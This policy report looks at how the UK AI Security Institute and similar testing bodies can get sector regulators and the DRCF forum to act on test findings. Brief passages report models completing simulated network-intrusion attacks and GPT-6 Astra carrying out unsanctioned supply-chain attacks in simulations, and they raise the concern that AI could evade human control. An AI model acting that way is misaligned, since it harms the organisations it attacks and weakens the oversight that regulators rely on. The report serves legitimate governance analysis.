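# How AI testing institutes can get sector regulators to act on their findings

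## Who tests AI models and who can enforce the law

An AI testing institute is a government body that evaluates frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) and tells officials and the public what risks it finds. The United Kingdom set up the first in 2023, and other countries followed. Most of these institutes cannot compel or punish anyone. Sector regulators, such as those for finance, medicines, communications or data protection, have the legal authority to demand information, order changes, impose fines or take a product off the market.

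On 1 December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of a hacking test. It had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose security design had passed a review. Nobody had planted a way to break in, so a model had to find its own. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). However, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that apply in public use, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). AISI added in the accompanying blog post that the network had no active defenders and that a setup error had given the models extra starting access.

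Even with those limits, a government would want somebody to act on a result like this. AISI could not order OpenAI to change or withdraw the model, or any company to strengthen its network. The official response that Constantin reported came from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, which also cannot issue fines. It advised organisations to reassess their resilience.

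### What a testing institute does

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between then prime minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak announced the institute that November at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. AISI says its mission is to equip governments "with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by ...".

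Much of the work is capability testing, in which staff set a model a dangerous task and record how far it gets. Before Zero Energy, AISI used an easier simulated network called The Last Ones. The attack on it has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to takeover, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average.

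Safeguard testing measures how hard it is for an ordinary or malicious user to get past the protections a developer has put around the model. A regulator reading a result needs to know which kind of test produced it. A capability test with safeguards off, like Zero Energy, measures what the model could do for someone who had removed or evaded its protections, not what a paying customer can get out of the product today.

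AISI also studies whether models misbehave without being asked to. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks reach a target by tampering with software it relies on. AISI also does more general research, including a study in *Science* of how conversational AI persuades people, and Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations.

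Testing happens before and after release. Before release, a developer can fix a weakness without anyone ordering it to. A minister told the House of Lords in June that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with early access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). After release, AISI needs no permission to examine models that anyone may download. It found that two such open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured that gap at six to ten months.

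### Access, staff and money

AISI can test closed models before release only if their developers agree. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to make companies share models, and that changing this would take legislation. They consider the goodwill AISI relies on no longer certain because in September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and access resumed only after 17 days.

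The arrangement has still been productive. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) said in its last annual report that AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, had access agreements with the major frontier developers and employed over 100 technical staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's pre-release tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. These achievements reflect activity and good relations with developers, but they do not show how often a test result changed what a regulator did, which is harder to count.

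Public figures on AISI's funding are less clear than those on its staff. The government announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became AISI. AISI mentions only "substantial funding and computing resources" on its home page. Its running costs for 2026–27 were to come out of DSIT's day-to-day budget, for which the department asked Parliament for £917.8 million in total. DSIT ceased to exist a few months into that financial year.

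### Which department AISI answers to

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and within days abolished DSIT, which Sunak had created a little over three years earlier. He divided its work among other departments, but official statements differ on where AISI would go.

The UK government's fact sheet of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes*, says ministers moved responsibility for AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of government. Another notice, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, says they moved it to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet (OPMC). AISI continued to describe itself as part of DSIT, including at the foot of the page where it published the Zero Energy results in December.

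AISI belongs to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet (OPMC), a new office led by the cabinet secretary, Antonia Romeo (Markson, 2026, *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*). The OPMC contains the prime minister's own staff and the core functions of the Cabinet Office, so the two government notices conflict less than they seem to. The fact sheet's sentence about AISI comes under the OPMC heading. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reported that three ministers, Louise Haigh, Jonathan Reynolds and Lisa Nandy, signed a letter in September assigning the institute to the OPMC, so the line on AISI's website is out of date. That same month the Cabinet Office, not a technology department, announced AISI's new vice-chair (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

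The move has brought AISI closer to the prime minister. On 29 November its directors wrote to him directly (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The next day Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee, including the institute's view that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", a view its directors called highly uncertain, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

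It has also put AISI further from the departments that are responsible for the regulators. DSIT used to share oversight of Ofcom, the communications regulator, with the culture department, which now has all of it, according to *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026). Koopman reported that the culture department will also take responsibility for cyber security policy and for the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law. AI growth and investment went to the business department. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, works across the business department and the OPMC. Rachel Coldicutt, a consultant Ball interviewed, expected people in technology policy to need to deal with three times as many officials as before.

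Members of Parliament had trouble reaching the institute during the same months. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to AISI's director that his committee had asked for a meeting in July, heard nothing definite until September, and then received a date when members would be away. The reorganisation may explain part of the delay, but a sector regulator with a question about a finding would write to the same office and might face similar delays.

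### Institutes in other countries

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with bodies like AISI, several of which had British help. The American one is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly CAISI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that writes standards and measurement methods but does not regulate. Like AISI, it tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers.

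Japan's institute, founded in February 2024, is part of the public Information-technology Promotion Agency and works with several ministries. Its best-known products are guides to evaluating models and to red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Australia announced its institute in November 2025 with A$29.9 million in funding and placed it in the industry department. The Australian government chose to rely mainly on existing laws, so it expects the institute to support the regulators who apply them. Neither institute has enforcement powers.

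In the European Union, by contrast, the AI Office is part of the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to require documents from a developer, evaluate the model itself, have it restricted or withdrawn from the market, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Staff in Brussels can therefore pass a worrying test result to colleagues in the same institution, working under the same law, while the OPMC in London has to pass it to a separate body that may have no power over the developer.

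### Sector regulators and their powers

A sector regulator is a public body with legal powers over one field. For example, the Financial Conduct Authority supervises financial firms, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency supervises medicines and medical devices. Here the term also covers regulators that oversee one subject across every field, such as the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) for personal data and the Competition and Markets Authority for competition. The communications, data protection, competition and financial conduct regulators coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), but each keeps its own powers.

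These powers differ from law to law, but there are usually four, which increase in severity. The mildest is the information request, which obliges a company to hand over documents or answer questions. AISI lacks even this power. The second is an order to do something or stop doing it, such as using personal data in a particular way. The third is the fine. According to DSIT, Ofcom can fine a service up to £18 million or 10% of its global revenue under the Online Safety Act. The most severe is the ban, which suspends a service, withdraws a product or removes a firm's permission to trade. Regulators use bans least, and sometimes need a court's agreement. For example, Ofcom has to ask a court before it can have a service blocked in the UK.

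Each stronger enforcement action requires more proof and gives the company more chances to object. A regulator may need little more than a reasonable concern to request information, so that is the action a test result can most easily support.

The UK decided in 2023 to leave AI to these existing bodies, mainly because the harm an AI system can do depends on its use. The same model may summarise meeting notes in one office and help assess patients in another, and a health regulator knows far more about the second use than a general AI regulator would. Ministers also worried that a new body would duplicate existing ones and that detailed legislation would soon be out of date. The government's white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, instead set out five broad principles, on matters such as safety, fairness and accountability, for each regulator to apply in its own field without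 a new statute.

Ministers steer the system largely by letter. In January 2026 the Chancellor and two secretaries of state wrote to the Bank of England and its Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, about innovation with AI. *The Bank and the PRA's response to HMT, DSIT and DBT* (Breeden and Woods, 2026) came out nine weeks later.

The reasoning works well for deployers, the organisations that use a model, but much less well for developers, the companies that build the models. A regulator's powers cover activities in its field, whereas AISI's results mostly concern what a model can do in any setting. In the case of Zero Energy, the Bank of England could ask banks whether they would survive such an attack, and Ofcom could ask telephone companies, but neither is an obvious body to give OpenAI an order. This mismatch is one reason people keep calling for a dedicated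 AI regulator.

### What counts as acting on a finding

A finding is a documented test result about a model, together with the conditions under which it holds. Regulators can act on one at four levels:

1. Acknowledged: the regulator confirms, publicly or in writing to the institute, that it has received and considered the finding.
2. Used in guidance: the regulator issues or changes its advice to firms, and the finding is part of the reason.
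3. Used in supervision: the regulator questions firms, inspects them or demands information because of the finding.
4. Used in enforcement: the finding forms part of the grounds for an order, a fine or a ban.

The information request, the lowest rung on the ladder of powers, thus normally belongs to level three, and the other powers belong to level four. A higher level is not always better, because guidance may be enough if firms could protect themselves by applying known security measures.

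A response counts towards these levels only if it comes from a body with enforcement power and rests on an identifiable finding. Burnham's remarks to the committee fail the first condition. So does the open letter of April 2026, *AI cyber threats*, in which two ministers, Kendall and Jarvis (2026), warned business leaders about new models. *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), from the technology trade association techUK, discusses the letter alongside AISI's results on Mythos, but that doesn't change who sent it. The NCSC's advice after Zero Energy doesn't count either, though it may be useful. The Bank of England is a regulator, and in late November it flagged risks from frontier models, but a general warning like this reaches level one only if the Bank ties it to a particular test.

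Level three is the hardest to observe. Supervisors do much of their work in confidence, and a bank has no reason to publish the questions it receives about its defences. The public record therefore probably understates how often regulators use findings in supervision. Fines and orders are easier to count because regulators usually announce them.

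## What joint forums of digital regulators have achieved

Four British regulators have coordinated their work on digital services through the DRCF since 2020. The forum cannot give its members orders, so its record is the best available evidence on how AISI can influence regulators through cooperation alone. That record is mixed. The DRCF has published a lot of joint research and trained many staff, and in a few cases one member has helped another write its rules or carry out its supervision. Its most ambitious project, an advice service for companies, helped those that got an answer but was slow and expensive.

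### Why the regulators formed the DRCF

The competition, data protection and communications regulators founded the forum in mid-2020. They already worked together in pairs and through a wider network of UK regulators, but they expected several new sets of rules to apply to the same companies at once. Ministers planned to put Ofcom in charge of regulating online harms. The ICO's code on how online services should treat children's data was before Parliament. The CMA was leading a taskforce on how to open up markets that large platforms dominated. In the forum's founding paper, *Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum*, the three concluded that online platforms called for closer cooperation than they had managed so far. The Financial Conduct Authority says it was an observer at first and became a full member in April 2021.

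AI has made the overlap between regulators worse. The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) lists the rules that could apply to a single shopping assistant that acts on a customer's behalf: data protection law (ICO), network security rules (ICO and Ofcom), financial regulation (FCA), online safety duties (Ofcom), and competition and consumer law (CMA).

### How it runs and what it may not do

The DRCF is not a legal entity. Under its *Terms of Reference* (2022), it is a voluntary forum that gives its members no formal advice or direction. The four chief executives must agree unanimously on the work plan, the budget and any new member. Their joint decisions do not override a member's own and "cannot direct or compel" any member. A member can leave by giving notice of three months or until the end of the current work plan, whichever is longer. The trade journalist Luis Rijo wrote that the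 regulators coordinate "with no power to break a deadlock" (Rijo (2026), in *DRCF*).

One of the four regulators' chief executives chairs the forum for a year at a time. Nikhil Rathi of the FCA handed over to Sarah Cardell of the CMA in 2025. A separate DRCF chief executive, initially appointed for two years, runs the work day to day with a core team, which had 16 people in 2024/25. Experts on loan from the regulators do most of the work on each project, and Ofcom provides much of the office support.

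The members split the central budget equally. A minister told Parliament that the ICO paid £81,754 towards it in 2022–23 (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*), so the four together paid about £327,000. That excludes the salaries of seconded staff, three of whom came from the ICO. The government has paid for the larger projects, including the advice service and an £800,000 online library of digital regulation that the DRCF is building.

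Every April the chief executives publish a work plan for the year and a report on the previous year. The plan for 2026/27 includes research into consumer attitudes to AI risks, a review of the regulatory measures for managing them, and a Research Lab to coordinate the members' research agendas (DRCF (2026)). MLex's *Fast-moving AI set as priority for UK cross-agency regulatory oversight* (2026) quotes the forum's aim of "generating cross-cutting insights that help shape and inform" its approach to AI. That describes most of the forum's work, and decisions stay with the members.

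### Research, horizon scanning and training

The simplest output is joint research, in which two or more members share the cost of a study that each of them needs. In 2024/25, members surveyed 4,000 consumers about generative AI and 750 organisations that develop or use it. Of the consumers, 92% had heard of generative AI and 70% wanted developers to do more to stop it producing harmful content.

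The DRCF's *2024/25 Annual Report* (2025) estimates that joint AI research alone "likely saved each regulator £200k". If so, the four regulators saved £800,000 in total, more than twice the DRCF's central budget two years earlier. But the DRCF did not show how it calculated the figure, which holds only if each regulator would otherwise have commissioned the same research itself. A regulator with a tight budget might have gone without. The surveys informed the members, but the DRCF did not connect them to any particular rule, inspection or case.

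Horizon scanning means studying a technology before it causes many complaints. The forum has covered quantum computing, digital identity, synthetic media and, in March 2026, agentic AI (systems that plan and carry out tasks with limited supervision). For the agentic AI paper, specialists from the four regulators held a workshop on four possible futures, each combining high or low capability with high or low adoption. For each future, they looked for places where their powers would reinforce each other and where their requirements would clash.

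The regulators state at the outset that the paper is no guide to their current or future policy. They also confined it to risks they have a mandate to address, and set aside broader societal ones. An AISI result about consumer fraud by AI agents would fit such a paper well, but one about models evading human control would probably fall outside it, however serious. As one sign of how quickly agents were improving, the regulators cited scores on GAIA, a public benchmark. GPT-4 with plugins had once scored 15%, against 92% for people, and leading systems now scored in the mid-to-high 80s. The regulators warned that repeated attempts at a benchmark can inflate scores, and a testing institute with unpublished tests could help with this problem.

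Of the forum's activities, training reaches the most people. More than 1,000 attended its sessions for regulators' staff in 2024/25, on subjects from the FCA's consumer rules to AI assurance, which means checking whether AI systems do what their suppliers promise. The regulators also exchange graduate recruits and had 37 people in a digital skills mentoring scheme. In July 2026 they published lessons from using generative AI in their own offices, including how to govern it and how to find harmful online design patterns (SCL's *DRCF shares insights about innovating with generative AI* (2026)). This work may well make the members better at their jobs, but the forum has measured only attendance.

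### Where cooperation reached a regulator's conduct

The clearest case involves Ofcom and the ICO. Ofcom had to write codes of practice for companies under the Online Safety Act, and these codes are binding in practice. The measures it might ask for, such as checking users' ages, involve personal data, so it consulted the ICO throughout the drafting. In May 2024 the two regulators published a statement on how they would work together on online services.

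The ICO and the CMA have also worked together on online advertising. Google had made formal commitments to the CMA about its Privacy Sandbox, a plan to change how advertisers track people in the Chrome browser. The two regulators monitored those commitments together, with the CMA looking after competition and the ICO after privacy. They also discussed the wider advertising market while the ICO wrote guidance on "consent or pay" models, in which a website charges people who refuse tracking.

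In each of these cases, one regulator already had a legal task to finish, the other had a law of its own at stake, and only two of the four members did the work. The surveys and foresight papers lack these features. It is hard to say how much credit the DRCF deserves. Its founding members say they had strong working relationships before 2020, and the ICO and Ofcom would have had to talk about age checks anyway. The forum probably led them to talk earlier and more regularly.

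The foresight paper on AI agents led to more in 2026 than such papers normally do. The regulators published it on 31 March. On 30 October they issued the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents. On 16 November they wrote to ministers to report on their joint work and set out what they expect of firms that bring such products to market (DRCF (2026)). The move from a paper that disclaimed any policy to shared expectations of firms took seven and a half months, though the spread of the products must have sped it up. Outside evidence could enter this process before the expectations are written, while the regulators are still deciding which risks to name.

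### The AI and Digital Hub

The forum's most ambitious attempt at joint action was the AI and Digital Hub, a free, government-funded advice service that ran for a year from April 2024. A company could describe a product, ask how the rules applied to it and get one joint answer from all the regulators concerned. The idea came from research by the consultancy EY Seren, which found that innovators wanted a single point of contact.

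To qualify, an applicant's product had to use AI or digital technology, be innovative, offer some benefit to consumers, businesses or the economy, and raise questions for at least two DRCF members. The Hub's advice was informal and not binding. In return, applicants agreed to let the Hub publish anonymised case studies so that other firms could learn from their questions.

For each accepted query, the Hub appointed a lead regulator to produce the answer with policy and legal specialists from the others. Every regulator involved then had to approve the text through its internal procedure. A board of directors from the four regulators met fortnightly to settle problems.

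According to the DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025), the Hub received 30 applications. It gave full answers to 9 organisations and partial help to another 11. The other 10 did not meet the conditions, lacked information or withdrew. Most applicants were small or micro businesses, and most asked about AI. The published cases included age checks on a site where users post content, data protection in a health discussion forum, and the use of AI to assist financial advisers.

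The target was to answer applications within eight weeks (56 days). Accepted applications took between 93 and 169 days, so the fastest overran by about two-thirds and the slowest took about three times the target.

The DRCF published the costs in an annex, which few public bodies do for a pilot of this size. Setting up the Hub cost £256,009 and running it cost £1,013,239, a total of £1,269,248. The running costs included £209,741 for marketing, video, evaluation, website changes, events and travel. The rest is "resourcing", presumably staff time. The cost per query depends on what one counts:

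| Costs counted | Total | Per organisation helped (20) | Per full answer (9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pilot, including set-up | £1,269,248 | £63,500 | £141,000 |
| Running costs only | £1,013,239 | £50,700 | £112,600 |
| Resourcing in the running year only | £803,498 | £40,200 | £89,300 |

Over the whole pilot, the average cost of a full answer was between £63,500 and £141,000, because partial help took some effort but presumably less than a full answer. A permanent service could spread its fixed costs over more queries and would not have to be set up again. The case studies also reached firms that never applied. But even on the most generous estimate in the table, an informal opinion cost about £40,000.

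Demand for the Hub was low from the start. It received only 30 applications, even though the regulators promoted it at almost 70 events and a marketing agency's campaign got 3.1 million views on LinkedIn. Applications increased after the campaign.

Many applicants also did not know what to ask. Some knew too little about the law to see where their problem lay, and others could not frame a question that concerned more than one regulator. The team responded by publishing a sample question and answer and by talking to applicants before anyone started drafting. It found that this saved time later.

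The approval process also took time because the four regulators had different procedures and tolerance for risk, and in some areas were still writing the policy that an applicant was asking about. They sped it up by sharing rough drafts earlier, so that disagreements surfaced before the text was nearly finished. The DRCF admitted that fully cohesive answers were still a goal.

In October 2025 the DRCF launched a successor, the Thematic Innovation Hub, which engages with many firms on one theme at a time. Its first series, on agentic AI, consisted of a call for input, a webinar, policy sessions, and roundtables in London and Edinburgh. Firms said that agents act faster than current governance can review them, and asked for common standards across the regulators (DRCF (2026)). The thematic format costs less per firm and gives the regulators a broader picture, but it is less useful to a company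 with a specific question.

### Forums in other countries

Several countries have set up similar bodies. The Dutch Digital Regulation Cooperation Platform dates from October 2021 and has nearly the same mix of members as the DRCF, with authorities for consumers and markets, financial markets, data protection and the media. Australia's Digital Platform Regulators Forum, formed in March 2022, has no financial regulator. Its members are the competition, communications and privacy regulators and the eSafety Commissioner, who deals with online abuse. In Canada, the Competition Bureau, the broadcasting and telecommunications commission and the Privacy Commissioner set up the Canadian Digital Regulators Forum in June 2023, and the Copyright Board joined later. Ireland's Digital Regulators Group consists of the data protection, communications, media, and competition and consumer regulators.

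None of the four forums has powers of its own, and each member remains responsible for its own law. Unlike the other two, the Irish and Dutch forums each have two members that share enforcement of the European Union's Digital Services Act. This is useful because the law requires part of those members' cooperation whether or not the forum meets.

Their public results are mostly papers. In 2023, for example, the Australian regulators published working papers on algorithms and on large language models, covering the technology's possible effects on competition, privacy, online safety and the media. Like the DRCF's horizon scanning, these papers give members a common starting point but don't commit any of them to act.

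In June 2023 the DRCF launched the International Network for Digital Regulation Cooperation to link such bodies (DRCF). More than 300 people attended a workshop that the network held in Paris in November 2024 with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that studies economic policy. In a closing statement, members resolved to keep sharing knowledge. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has cited the DRCF as a source of good practice in his proposal for a forum among EU bodies. Other countries evidently find the model attractive, but the network has not tried to find out whether it leads to better decisions.

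### Who has evaluated the forums

Most of what the public knows about the DRCF comes from the DRCF itself. Its annual reports list activities and repeat favourable remarks from outsiders. DRCF staff sought better evidence for *Delivering impact through cooperation* (2024). They surveyed colleagues in the member regulators, collected comments from companies and counted more than 160 mentions of the forum in public documents between 2020 and 2023. Some companies told them that the joint paper by the ICO and the CMA on manipulative website design had a clear message, and the DRCF believes the work influenced firms. This is promising, but it comes from people with a stake in the forum or in good relations with it, and a count of mentions measures how well known the forum is rather than what it has achieved.

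The DRCF commissioned the Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services (CSES) to review the Hub. CSES interviewed participants, read the documents and gathered feedback. It found that firms understood their obligations better, saved time and money, and felt more confident. One applicant would otherwise have launched without knowing which rules applied, and another made the UK its priority market after getting advice. CSES praised the governance, criticised the mismatch between what applicants expected and what the Hub could deliver, and said promotion should have started earlier. It recommended expanding the Hub modestly, adding services such as regulatory sprints, and handling simple questions separately from complex ones.

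This evidence is also limited. The DRCF paid for the evaluation and published its own summary of it. Only 20 organisations received help, and the summary describes no comparison with similar firms that got none. Applicants who have just received free advice from four regulators are also unlikely to criticise it harshly.

In December 2021, when the DRCF was 18 months old, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee recommended that the government put it on a statutory footing and let it settle conflicts by directing its members. Five years later, the forum remains voluntary. The committee was judging the forum's design, and nobody appears to have published an independent study of whether the forum has changed its members' decisions.

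### Whether testing institutes take part

No testing institute belongs to the DRCF, and AISI could not join under the present terms. Members must be independent public bodies with statutory powers over digital services. AISI is not independent, because it is part of central government, and it has no such powers.

AISI was also absent from the quarterly roundtables that the DRCF held in 2024/25 with 13 other bodies, including the Bank of England, the medicines regulator, the Care Quality Commission and the Gambling Commission. There is no sign of a published agreement between AISI and the forum. The institute has said that it wants to inform regulators, and techUK (2025) described its research agenda as including sharing findings with them where appropriate. The two may well talk informally, but there is no visible channel between them, and so no public result to report.

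AISI signs agreements mainly with other institutes. In May 2026 it signed a memorandum of understanding with its Australian counterpart to share information on frontier capabilities, testing methods and research (UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks*). *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) studied how AISI could work with the EU's AI Office and distinguished four levels of engagement: collaboration, coordination, communication and separation. AISI and the British regulators' forum seem to be somewhere between communication and separation, even though both are public bodies in the same country.

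Some members act on frontier AI outside the forum. In May 2026 Britain's financial regulators issued a joint statement on the cyber risks of frontier models, telling firms to manage the risks that come through suppliers and open-source software. The law firm Cooley noted in *Busy Week for AI* that the statement reinforced existing expectations and added no new rules.

The United States tried a different design, in which the testing institute leads the other agencies. In November 2024 the Commerce Department announced TRAINS, a taskforce chaired by what was then called the US AI Safety Institute, to coordinate research and testing of advanced models across fields that matter to national security (DataGuidance). Its first members were defence, energy, homeland security and health research agencies, which have the secret information and expertise that dangerous-capability tests require. Most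 of them do not fine companies or take products off the market, so the taskforce solves a testing problem without making enforcement any easier.

### What a body without powers can copy

Much of what the DRCF does needs no legal power. Its members share the cost of surveys, lend each other staff and train each other's employees. A testing institute could do all three with regulators. Secondments look especially promising. An AISI tester who spent six months at the FCA would learn what its supervisors need, and an FCA supervisor seconded to AISI would learn to interpret test results. AISI would have to find staff to send, but its technical staff is several times the size of the DRCF's core team.

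AISI could take part in the DRCF without a change to the membership rules, either as a project partner or as an observer. The DRCF's terms allow members to run projects with partners that have expertise in digital technology, as AISI does. The new Research Lab or the review of measures for managing AI risks would be a sensible first project. There is also a precedent for observers, since the FCA was one. The founders planned to invite a senior official from the sponsoring department to some meetings, so the idea of a government body attending is not new. Either arrangement would give AISI a regular hearing from four regulators at once, but it would still need the roundtables to reach the medicines regulator and the Bank of England.

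Joint advice carries over less well to AISI. The Hub's answers were useful because each regulator could explain how it interpreted its own law. AISI can report what a model does under test, but a company or supervisor would still have to ask someone else about the legal consequences. AISI also lacks a member's bargaining position. The ICO and Ofcom listened to each other because each could make the other's rules harder to apply. A regulator that ignores AISI risks little more than embarrassment if something goes wrong.

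AISI should therefore follow the timing of the successful cases. Ofcom consulted the ICO when it had codes to write, and the regulators wrote their expectations on AI agents when products were about to arrive. Regulators are far more likely to act on a test result that reaches them during drafting than on one that arrives after publication, so AISI needs to know their calendars. These are largely public, because the DRCF and its members publish work plans every year.

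Regulators should avoid the Hub's approval process when responding jointly to AISI findings. If four regulators had to approve a shared reading of a finding and took as long as the Hub did, their response would come three to five and a half months later. AISI measured a four-to-seven-month lag for open-weight models, so a response at the slower end could appear at about the time anyone could download a model with the same ability. On urgent findings, one lead regulator should answer for the group, and the others should be free to add their views afterwards.

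Finally, regulators will need help framing their questions, as the Hub's applicants did. A supervisor will not get a usable answer by asking whether a model is safe for banks, but might by asking how often it can break into a given kind of network, and with which safeguards switched on. AISI should budget staff time for helping regulators with this. At the Hub's overall cost of £63,500 for each organisation helped, 20 such exchanges a year would cost about £1.3 million.

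## Working out which regulator can act on a finding

In early 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X over sexualised images made with Grok, a chatbot built into the site. Grok was also available as a separate service, but Ofcom could not investigate that service in the same way because of how the Online Safety Act defines the services it covers, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026).

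Whenever AISI has a finding to pass on, it is difficult to work out which regulator can act on it. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reported that at least 13 UK regulators have a remit relating to AI, and none of them deals only with AI. Each enforces laws about particular activities and harms, so AISI needs to match its finding to a law as well as a subject.

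### Five questions

Before it sends a finding to a regulator, an institute should answer five questions:

1. What harm does the finding point to?
2. Who is legally answerable for that harm: the developer, the deployer or the user?
3. Which law covers the harm when that party causes it?
4. Does the power reach this company, including one based abroad?
5. What proof does the law demand, and what remedy does it allow?

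To work out which regulator can act on a finding, an institute first needs to identify the harms that could result. AISI reports capabilities, such as completing a 32-step attack on a network, while laws deal with harms, such as a bank's customers losing access to their money.

Several parties may be answerable for one harm, so the institute should work through the last three questions for each of them. If no law covers the developer, one may still cover the deployer. If no regulator has a usable power over any of the parties, the institute has found a regulatory gap.

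The answer to the fourth question depends on the law. Data protection law can apply to a foreign company that offers services to people in the UK or monitors their behaviour. Medical device rules apply to products on the UK market, wherever the manufacturer is based. Whether UK copyright law applies to the copying of works for training data depends largely on where the copying happened.

The fifth question decides how much the institute should ask the regulator to do, since the stronger powers need more proof.

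### Why most laws bind deployers

UK law mostly places duties on whoever carries out an activity, such as lending money, treating patients or running a website where people post, whatever software they use. OpenAI therefore has duties as the operator of ChatGPT, but few as the maker of a model that a bank builds into its own systems. In evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said that very few rules apply to developing, fine-tuning, hosting, selling or buying AI, and only in safety fields such as medicine.

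In April 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that nearly all AI systems should still be regulated where organisations use them, with AISI supplying evidence about the risks (Hansard). But the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concluded that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are badly placed to spot the risks. The committee wants companies at every stage of the supply chain to have due diligence duties that depend on their role and the severity of the risk.

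AISI's finding about a model identifies the developer, but the law may place the duty on hundreds of companies that use the model, and AISI may not know which ones. A regulator can find out by asking the firms in its field whether they use the model, what they use it for and what protections they have in place. This is a modest request, and it would already count as using the finding in supervision.

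Deployers also have limited options for dealing with a flaw in the model. A bank can add checks or switch supplier, but it cannot retrain the model, so hundreds of deployers may each have to work around a problem that the developer could fix once.

Data protection law is the main exception. William Malcolm of the ICO told the Joint Committee on Human Rights (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026) that his office's remit covers personal data anywhere in the AI supply chain, starting with the training of the model. The ICO can therefore act directly against a developer if, for example, a test shows that a model repeats private details from its training data. It can order a company to stop using data and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Data (Use and Access) Act adds powers to compel witnesses and to require a technical report at the company's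 expense. Such a report would let the ICO check AISI's result against the developer's own systems.

The ICO can act only where personal data is involved, and it cannot veto new products. Companies also dispute their role in handling data. When the ICO audited suppliers of AI recruitment tools, it found that several had wrongly described themselves as "processors", who handle data on a client's instructions, and so avoided the heavier duties of "controllers", who decide how and why to use it (Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK*).

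### A model that can break into networks

When an intruder stops a service or steals data, the crime is a matter for the police. Regulators have most power over the organisation that runs the network, and the right regulator depends on what that organisation does. For instance, Ofcom enforces security duties on telephone and internet companies, and the ICO can act against almost any organisation that fails to protect personal data.

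Financial firms face the most developed rules. The FCA, the Bank of England and its Prudential Regulation Authority require banks and insurers to identify services, such as payments, whose failure would do serious damage. A firm must decide how much disruption to each service would be intolerable and show that it could stay within that limit in a severe but plausible scenario. AISI's Zero Energy result could change what counts as plausible. A supervisor could ask a bank to assume an attacker with that level of skill and show how it would recover, without evidence that the bank has broken a rule. An order or a fine would need proof of weaknesses at that bank, which a test on a simulated network cannot provide.

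The financial regulators also have powers over some companies outside finance. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The regulators can then make rules for that supplier, demand information, give it directions and, in the worst case, stop it serving financial firms. A developer whose model many banks relied on might qualify, as might the cloud company hosting it.

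This power applies only after the Treasury has designated the company, and it covers only the services the company provides to financial firms. If a criminal uses the same model to attack a bank, the developer's service to its banking customers has not failed, so the power is a poor fit for the Zero Energy result. It would be much better suited to a finding such as a model taking reckless actions when a bank gives it access to internal systems.

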